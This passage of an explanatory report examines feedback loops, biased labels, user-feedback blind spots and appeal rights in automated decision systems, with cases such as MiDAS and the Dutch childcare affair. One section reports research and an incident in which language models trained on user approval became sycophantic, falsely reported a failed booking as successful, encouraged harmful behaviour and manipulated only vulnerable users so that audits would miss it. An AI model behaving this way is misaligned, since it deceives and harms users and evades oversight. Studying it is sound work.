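however many rounds follow. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they label a tenth, it is 10δ, and if they label none, the formula gives no limit at all. The people must label as they would have done before the model existed, which is a good reason to keep its answers off their screens.

A blind audit, in which people judge cases without seeing the machine's recommendation, works better for X-rays than for hotline calls, because a hotline screener's judgement is only a forecast. Auditors can use blind judgements to test whether the score influences screeners, but they need a visit or a later event to find out who was right.

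### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Even a recorded outcome that everyone agrees on can be misleading. Suppose a model correctly warns that 100 patients will die without more treatment, and the treatment saves 30 of them. The records show 70 deaths and 30 apparent false alarms. If the hospital improves and saves 60, the records show 60 apparent false alarms, and the model looks less accurate even though its warnings helped save more patients. A new model trained on these records will underestimate how likely such patients are to die without the extra treatment.

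The 2020 paper by Adam and colleagues mentions a well-known earlier case in which a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Those patients had died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care, but the model's predictions treated asthma itself as protective.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes.

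| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The information recorded about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans |
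| Outcome | What happens to the person | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

Selective labels belong to the model loop, and prevented deaths belong to the outcome loop. In the outcome loop, a decision can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. In Pagan and colleagues' loan example, charging a borrower more because of a high predicted risk helps to make the prediction come true, whereas treating a patient has the opposite effect. They list only one of the 24 papers they reviewed under the outcome loop.

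Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the medical version with data from 130,000 patients. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, then changed the recorded outcome for some of the patients it had correctly flagged, as if the warning had saved them. They retrained the model on the altered records, set its threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged.

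Specificity fell from 44 to 27 percent after one retraining, even though only 5 percent of correct warnings had saved anyone. In the published version of the study, the model lost between 9 and 39 percent of its original specificity after one retraining, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

This seems a surprisingly large effect for so few changed labels, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model called safe, so they changed 1 percent of the patients it had correctly cleared into deaths. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die (an invented round number), the model correctly flags 90, and 5 percent of these is 4 or 5 lives saved. At a specificity of 44 percent, it correctly clears 396 of the 900 survivors, and 1 percent of these is about 4 extra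 deaths. Neglect would account for nearly half of the changed labels. To catch deaths among patients who looked safe, the hospital has to lower the threshold, which flags many more survivors. This would also explain why specificity over all the retrainings fell by 20 percent when 5 percent of warnings worked and by only 31 percent when half of them did.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a tool that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death. The training data for a separate model that predicts death contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the first tool's correct warnings worked, the data contained 185 fewer deaths, and the second model's specificity was 54 percent instead of 63 percent.

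A study of a real system suggests a smaller effect. Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, which predicts when patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain the model, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and checked the records for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers then simulated retraining. In the simulation closest to what they had observed, they assumed that about 10 percent of alerts prevented a bad outcome, and the model's ranking accuracy fell by under 2 percent with each retraining. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, it fell by 9.5 percent after one retraining. But the losses added up over successive retrainings,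 so the risk is greater for a hospital that updates its model every few months than for one that does so once.

The danger increases when the hospital replaces the old model with a new one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to wrong estimates of risk. The new model has learned from the outcomes of patients who were treated because of the old model's scores. If it gives such patients low scores, staff may stop treating them, and patients whom that treatment would have saved will die.

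Treatment decisions also make a model harder to monitor, because a hospital sees what happens without treatment only in the patients it leaves untreated. In simulations in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), greater trust in the model sometimes meant that its deterioration took much longer to detect. This happened when the model had deteriorated most for high-risk patients, since clinicians who trusted it treated nearly all of them. When the deterioration was spread differently, trust made little difference.

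Hospitals need to record which patients triggered a warning and what staff did about it. Vaid advised health systems to start tracking this, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. Developers could then exclude from the training data any patient who triggered a warning and did not deteriorate, since nobody can tell whether the warning was false or the treatment worked. Colacci and colleagues found that this may help, but in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, excluding patients affected by a warning did not fully restore specificity. Excluding patients also removes false alarms that the model needs to learn from.

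Randomly hiding the score, as the Colorado trial did, gives cleaner data because the score cannot affect outcomes for the children whose scores stay hidden, although the agency's visits still can. But an agency that had already shown a score to be beneficial would struggle to justify hiding it from anyone.

### Approval in place of correctness

Developers can train language models directly on users' ratings, which creates a further problem. Suppose caseworkers put questions to an assistant, and their own first view is right 70 percent of the time. They give a thumbs-up to 90 percent of the answers that match that view and 40 percent of those that don't.

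| Invented figures | Answers that are right | Answers that get a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that is always right | 100% | 75% |
| Assistant that always agrees with the user | 70% | 90% |

Training on approval would favour the second assistant. Collecting more ratings would not help, because it would only make the estimates of 75 and 90 more precise.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said that these clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users' ratings can favour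 agreeable answers. It also said that the update's changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The clicks may not have been the only cause. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. Before release, the company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial measured whether users liked the model, so it could not reveal that the model had learned to win their approval. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

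Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour that the user wanted to justify.

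In a mixed group where only 2 percent of users responded well to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving acceptably towards everyone else. A random audit alone could miss this, because a sample of 50 conversations would have about a 36 percent chance of including none of the vulnerable users. Using another language model to filter out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

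The simulated users were built to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments cannot be used to estimate how often real users would do so. They do show that a model can learn to exploit a small group without anyone intending it, and that this would be hard to detect from the average rating.

Developers can still use ratings to find problems without training the model to maximise them. A thumbs-down can direct a developer to a conversation worth reading, and someone who knows the right answer can then decide what the model should have said. Developers can also test for flattery by asking the same question twice with opposite hints about what the user believes. The invented hotline could give an assistant the same family's file twice, once with a note that the worker is worried and once with a note that the family seems fine. If the assistant's summary of the evidence changes with the note, it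 is telling workers what they already think.

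## Affected people whom user feedback does not represent

User feedback can mislead developers even when users are honest and competent. Users can report only the errors they notice, and they most easily notice the ones that waste their own time. An error that costs someone else a month's income may look to the user like any other finished case.

### Errors made, noticed and reported

The number of errors that an agency hears about from its users is

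errors reported = errors made × share that users notice × share of those that users report

Suppose a benefits agency's software handles 10,000 claims a month and makes 400 errors. Caseworkers see its recommendations and decide.

| Error (invented figures) | Made | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a caseworker a claim that a colleague has already settled | 100 | 90% | 50% | 45 |
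| Recommends stopping a payment to someone entitled to it | 200 | 20% | 25% | 10 |
| Fails to suggest a supplement to someone entitled to it | 100 | 2% | 50% | 1 |

The caseworkers correct every error they notice, but each month 160 people still lose a payment and 98 go without a supplement. The agency gets 56 reports, 45 of them about duplicated claims. If it fixes that fault, reports fall by 80 percent and the caseworkers have good reason to be pleased with the software, but 258 people a month still lose money.

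Caseworkers notice the duplicates because they have to deal with them. When an error harms someone other than the user, nothing prompts the user to look again, and a user who does notice the error gains little by reporting it.

Meeting the affected person partly makes up for this. If claimants were interviewed in person, caseworkers might notice 60 percent of the wrongly stopped payments instead of 20 percent, and send 30 reports instead of 10. If the agency later replaced the interviews with an online form, these reports would fall by two-thirds. A manager could easily mistake the fall for an improvement, even though the software would be making as many errors as before.

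Reporting an error also takes time. If each report took ten minutes and caseworkers had a daily target to meet, they might report 5 percent of the errors they noticed instead of 25 percent. Without interviews, the agency would then receive 2 reports for 200 wrongly stopped payments.

Better training would raise the share of errors that users notice, but only where the file or the claimant gives them something to notice.

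### People acted against, passed over or unaware

A claimant whose payment stops knows something has happened and has a strong reason to complain, but the complaint may go to a call centre and never reach the caseworker or the developer.

Someone whom the software wrongly passes over has little evidence of the error. A claimant who should have received a supplement sees no change in income and may not know that the supplement exists. The caseworker has no rejected application to reconsider, because the claimant never applied.

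Other people don't know that anyone made a decision about them. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, some of the families whose reports the teams closed got a visit from a support worker or an offer of voluntary services. The rest heard nothing, and often never learned that someone had reported them.

This ignorance does no harm to the many families who were spared a needless investigation. But a child who did need a visit is unlikely to complain about not getting one, and a parent who is causing the harm has a strong reason not to. Such cases may be common. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that the agency did not investigate. Some of those decisions may have been right at the time, because the harm could have begun later.

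Being unaware can accompany either of the other harms. A person can miss out on help without knowing that a score ruled them out, or owe a penalty they have never heard of.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that one large academic hospital used to choose patients for this help. It used the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

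The software automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it showed the patient's doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider the programme. It did not prompt doctors about patients below the 55th percentile. Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* that patients in roughly the bottom half "never got considered".

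The score was meant to find the sickest patients, but it was trained to predict the cost of their care in the following year. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the score predicted cost, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

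A developer who tested the score against its label, cost, would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The model also did not use race as an input. To estimate the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

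Doctors had some freedom to correct this, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who joined the programme with the same number of patients that each of the other rules would have chosen.

| Who joins the programme | Black patients | Share of all patients' chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients with the same scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the same scores and the worst predicted health | 26.9% | 6.4% |
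| Patients with the worst predicted health, whatever their score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the Black share by 8.6 percentage points over a random choice. Actual enrolment raised it by 0.9 points. The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but it gives a p-value of 0.83 for the difference, so they may have corrected none of it. The patients who joined were no sicker than randomly chosen patients would have been.

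The doctors were not entirely responsible for this result, because enrolment also depended on where a patient's doctor practised, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. But the result gives little reason to think that a professional's discretion will make up for a badly chosen label.

A doctor could see that a patient was ill without knowing that the software had left that patient off a list. Someone had to compare scores with health across thousands of patients to see the racial pattern. Obermeyer said that nobody, including the manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients, had caught the problem, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*.

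The problem was fairly simple to fix once someone knew about it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

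From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes how it worked. MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the quarterly wages their employers reported. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the software spread the quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who worked in April and drew benefits in June would then appear to have worked while drawing benefits.

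MiDAS sent these people a questionnaire. If they did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system's rules led to a finding of deliberate fraud. The result was the same if they ticked "I needed the money" when asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, even if they denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency collected it from people's tax refunds and wages.

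The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 of these findings and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

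The error rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved, but nearly 10,000 findings in those cases were still wrong. The comparison also can't show how many errors the investigators prevented, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random.

Staff involvement could mean very little. Staff sometimes made findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software. In one case an employee swore that she had decided a man's claims, but the system's log recorded that an automatic process had closed them about four hours after staff opened them. The number of automatic findings also depends on the definition. The agency once estimated that about 15 percent of its findings might fit the definition used in an earlier lawsuit, but in its final review it classed 64 percent of the cases it examined as resolved by computer.

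The rules made many errors hard to notice. An investigator looking at an unanswered questionnaire could not tell whether the claimant had ignored it or never received it. The agency's emails asked people to check their online accounts but did not mention fraud, and MiDAS kept mailing letters to addresses even after earlier ones had been returned. Because MiDAS searched six years of claims, many of the people it accused were no longer drawing benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. The court found that many learned of the debt only after the deadline to appeal.

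Investigators who followed the wage rule would also have repeated its mistakes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement, in which averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals.

In most of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. The fraud findings were still wrong, because fraud in Michigan requires intent. Such a mistake could turn a debt of $5,000 into one of $25,000 before interest.

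None of the people in the 62,784 reviewed cases had appealed, and the agency had settled only 4,955 other cases through appeals. If the agency had assumed that a finding was correct because nobody appealed it, it would have been wrong about 70 percent of the reviewed cases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

About 583,000 households in the Netherlands receive a childcare benefit, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. From 2013, the tax authorities scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system, relying mainly on the data protection authority's investigation and on parliamentary documents.

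The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They sent the highest-scoring ones to an official and suspended those families' payments. The official could label an application fraudulent but got no information about why its score was high. One of several dozen risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Lacking it raised the score, which appears to make nationality a risk factor, although the government told Amnesty International that it did not.

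These officials might honestly have said that the model worked well. Under the rules, a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough to reclaim all the benefit a family had received, so an official who found one had confirmed the model's high score. Officials did not check low-scoring applications by hand, so they could not tell whether those had just as many missing signatures. The model had learned from past applications that the authorities had classed as correct or incorrect, so it may have repeated earlier patterns of suspicion.

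Parents knew their own circumstances but could not find out what they had done wrong. When they asked which information was false or which document was missing, the tax authorities often did not answer. Parents could not get meaningful information about the model either. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Anyone labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 was automatically treated as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and so could not pay in instalments. Some lost their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, and by that June 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

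The model caused only part of this harm. Amnesty International calls it a small part of the affair, and the harsh repayment rules would have ruined families no matter how officials had selected them. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection methods, which gave them an incentive to accuse families of fraud whether or not they had committed it.

Some officials also singled out foreigners without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Explaining each score would have helped officials who wanted to treat parents fairly, but it would have done little to stop colleagues who already suspected parents because of where they came from.

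Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls a human in the loop an insufficient safeguard against discrimination and recommends that states ban risk profiling in social security. The Dutch affair strongly supports the first point but is weaker evidence for a complete ban, because the system combined a discriminatory model with unusually severe rules, and a different system might have neither.

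### When users can speak for affected people

Many users try to protect the people they make decisions about. Michigan's staff had been reluctant to find people guilty of fraud because they thought it "too punitive on the claimant". A contractor, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation partly to overcome this reluctance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency could instead have treated its staff's doubts as feedback on its fraud rules. The German bank adviser who corrected a man's income after his severance payment was also acting for someone the software had misjudged.

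The Colorado trial offers the best evidence that professionals with a model can help disadvantaged people. In the group without the tool, Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than others. Grimon and Mills estimate that these gaps were about half as large with the tool, although the changes were not statistically significant at the usual thresholds. Teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, which brought the investigation rate for these children close to that for other low-scoring children. The researchers saw no clear increase in harm as a result, but they could easily have missed one because only about 4 percent of the children in the trial were Black.

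This shows that workers can make better decisions for people who have no say in them. The workers' feedback might still not reveal the remaining harm, which appeared in hospital records that the teams did not see when they made their decisions.

Users also have their own values, which may differ from those of the affected person and the agency. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employment service that decides which jobseekers get training. The service may want to help particular groups improve their qualifications. A caseworker who does not know this may choose whoever is most likely to find a job. If different caseworkers serve different groups, each may make sensible choices and still undermine the service's overall aim, since none sees all the cases.

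A user can reasonably stand in for the affected person when the two talk, the mistake is visible in that one case, and the user can correct it without being penalised. The German adviser met all three conditions. The Dutch officials had no explanation of the scores and worked for an agency that needed to recover money. Some users can see a mistake but lack the power to correct it. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, British council officers who used a risk score for housing benefit claims could raise a claimant's score but not lower one that looked wrong.

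Giving users more time, information and authority would help with mistakes like these, but it would do much less for people whom the system never brings to a user's attention. A conscientious doctor at the American hospital might have argued for every patient on the list, but nothing in the software prompted doctors to ask who was missing from it.

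## Notice, human review and appeal for affected people

When the user misses an error, the affected person may be the only one left who can get it corrected. To do so, they may have to learn that someone made a decision about them and that a model contributed to it, get the reasons, correct any wrong data, and reach a reviewer who can change the result. The people who maintain the model must also learn of the correction, or the same fault could harm someone else.

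### Where the steps fail

Some people never hear of the decision, such as claimants whom the software did not consider for a supplement. Others receive a notice that leaves out important information, as in Michigan, where the agency's emails did not mention fraud.

People can win an appeal without knowing that the agency used a model. But they may waste the appeal disputing a caseworker's judgement when the error is in the records used to calculate a score, and nobody will connect their complaint with similar ones.

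Reasons for a decision help only if they contain something the person can check. If an agency tells a claimant "Your employer reported wages of $4,000 for June", a claimant who did not work in June can ask the employer for a letter saying so. "You do not meet the criteria" gives the claimant nothing to check. Another organisation may also have to correct its data, since the agency may have copied the wages from an employer or a debt from a credit agency. Even after the employer corrects its record, the decision will not change unless the agency recalculates the claim.

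A reviewer needs the authority to change the result and a reason to reconsider the case. A second employee who applies the same rule to the same record will usually reach the same answer. Even when an appeals office restores a payment, it may close the file without telling the developers.

At the invented benefits agency, 160 people a month wrongly lose a payment because caseworkers miss the software's errors. Suppose the following happens to them.

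| Step (invented figures) | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Read a notice of the decision | 90% | 144 |
| Get a reason they can check | 50% | 72 |
| Appeal before the deadline | 50% | 36 |
| Reach a reviewer who corrects the error | 75% | 27 |
| Appeals office tells the developers | 33% | 9 |

Three-quarters of these appeals succeed, but only 27 of the 160 people get their money back. Giving everyone a reason they could check would double that number to 54, if the other shares stayed the same. A perfect appeals panel would raise it only to 36.

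### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

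Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. Züger and colleagues report that the article has led organisations to include people in increasingly automated processes as a formality. They cite critics who warn that a company might be exempt from the rules even if that person approves everything.

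In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice narrowed this way out in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

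Züger and colleagues take the SCHUFA ruling to mean that a process still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the software's recommendation. That is a sensible reading, but the case concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the Court did not say how much influence counts as strong. A poor score in that case led to a refusal almost every time. A bank whose advisers reject nearly every application with a red light would look similar, unlike a team such as the one in Colorado, which did not follow the score.

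In February 2025, the Court ruled on the right to an explanation in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not, because few people could understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

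These rights to an explanation apply only if the decision counts as automated. The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used to assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. It must also assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that these staff can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. If a decision seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets them ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

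| Step | GDPR | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a model was involved | Yes, if the decision is automated | Yes, even if a person decides |
| Get reasons | Yes, if the decision is automated | Yes, if the effect is serious enough |
| Correct the data | Yes | No individual right |
| Reach a reviewer | Yes, for automated decisions under the contract and consent exceptions | Staff must be able to override, but nobody can demand a review |
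| Get the model corrected | No specific right | Developers must monitor the system, but nobody can demand a change |

Most of the right-hand column does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and benefits, now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for systems built into products apply from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so delaying the high-risk requirements does not automatically postpone it. Anyone hoping to use it before December 2027 can check the amended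 Article 113, which sets the dates.

Even when all these rules apply, they will leave a gap where a person makes the final decision after seriously considering a model's score. The affected person will be able to get an explanation under the AI Act, but neither law will give them a right to a second reviewer. Any appeal will depend on other law, such as a country's rules on benefits.

By contrast, the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the old Article 22 with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, which should stop a company from escaping the rules by having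 someone click "approve". But British organisations need less justification for making decisions without human involvement, so affected people depend more on notice and review afterwards.

### Advice on getting a different result

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests explaining a decision by describing what would have changed it. Researchers call a person's ability to get a different result by changing things within their control "algorithmic recourse". Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat finding such advice as a search for the change a that has

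the lowest cost(a), provided that score(x + a) ≥ threshold

where x is the person's current data and a may include only changes the person can make.

Suppose a lender gives 3 points for each €100 of monthly income, subtracts 2 points for each €100 of monthly debt payments and adds 1 point for each year at the same address. Applicants need 60 points. Someone who earns €2,000 a month, pays €500 a month towards debts and has lived at the same address for four years gets 60 − 10 + 4 = 54. They could reach 60 by earning €200 more a month, paying €300 less a month towards debts or staying at the same address for six more years.

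The formula treats these changes as independent, but they may not be. If the better-paid job is in another city, the applicant loses the 4 points for the address and has to earn about €335 more. The lender also has to guess how hard each change would be for the applicant. Earning another €200 a month may be easy for someone who can work overtime and impossible for someone caring for a parent.

The advice can also become outdated. If the lender updates the model while the applicant is paying off a loan, the applicant may follow all the advice and still be refused. A lender could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a year, but it would then have to approve some loans that its newer model rates as too risky. It would also approve some high-risk applicants if they found ways to raise their scores without becoming better able to repay, such as replacing a recorded loan with an unrecorded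 one from a relative.

Recourse helps little when a score depends mainly on the past. A parent cannot undo an earlier child protection report, and advising people to avoid mental health services to lower their risk score could do serious harm.

Most importantly, recourse relies on the person changing, even though the agency may be at fault. If the €500 of debt payments belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant needs the lender to correct its records. The advice may at least reveal the mistake, because an applicant with no debts will wonder why the lender recommends paying some off.

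### What appeals show about errors

Appeals also provide evidence of how often the original decisions were wrong, but that evidence is easy to misread. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the US government funds as an alternative to traditional Medicare, its health insurance mainly for older people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve care before paying for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

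About 80 percent of appealed denials were overturned, but that rate can't be applied to all denials, because people do not choose at random which ones to appeal. A doctor with strong evidence that a patient needs care is more likely to appeal than one who expected a refusal. Some patients have a good case but are too ill, too busy or too poorly informed to appeal. This is the selective labels problem again, since nobody learns what a reviewer would have decided about the 88.5 percent of denials that were not appealed.

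If a is the share of denials that people appeal, r is the share of appeals that succeed and u is the share of the remaining denials that an appeal would have reversed, then

share of all denials that an appeal would reverse = a × r + (1 − a) × u

With KFF's figures, this is 0.093 + 0.885 × u.

| Share of unappealed denials that an appeal would have reversed (assumed) | Share of all denials |
|---|---|
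| 0% | 9% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 98% |

Based on the appeals data alone, the figure could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent. An insurer could narrow the range by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, the patient still had to wait for care, but the remedy would be a better request form rather than a better model. KFF's figures also cover all denials, whether or not software contributed to them.

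Reversal rates also depend on how the appeal works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports how often large insurers reversed their denials in 2025. Of the standard, non-urgent denials that were appealed, they reversed 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. A government inspector has suggested that this makes insurers look more closely at the first appeal. If so, the higher reversal rate partly reflects a better appeals process.

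The fall from 80.7 to 67 percent between the two years does not show that initial decisions improved, because the 2025 figure covers only standard requests at six large insurers, weighted by their enrolment. The new rules also do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so readers cannot tell from the 2025 data whether people appealed more often.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

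A high reversal rate is also the basis for a widely repeated claim that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, denied care using an AI with a "90 percent error rate". The tool, nH Predict, estimates how much further care patients leaving hospital will need, such as days in a nursing facility, by comparing them with similar past patients.

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), his family paid for nearly a year of care after the insurer stopped covering his rehabilitation. The patients also allege that the company told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length and disciplined those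 who did not. If that is true, human reviewers had little freedom to disagree with the estimates.

The 90 percent figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. The plaintiffs make this allegation in their complaint "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, citing a KFF study of insurance marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. Even if both figures were right, there would be fewer than 2 reversals for every 1,000 denials, and the figures would provide almost no information about the 998 denials that nobody appealed.

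UnitedHealth Group denies both claims, along with the alleged targets and discipline, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. The company says that doctors employed as medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

No court has decided who is right. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. It allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care. A right to human review would have applied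 regardless of the wording of a contract.

The ruling also shows how an appeals process can fail people who use it. Patients must normally finish a four-level appeal before going to court, and none of these patients had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the last stages so that no case could go further. The court excused them from finishing, partly because these practices would make the appeal futile. But a judge has to assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the company did these things.

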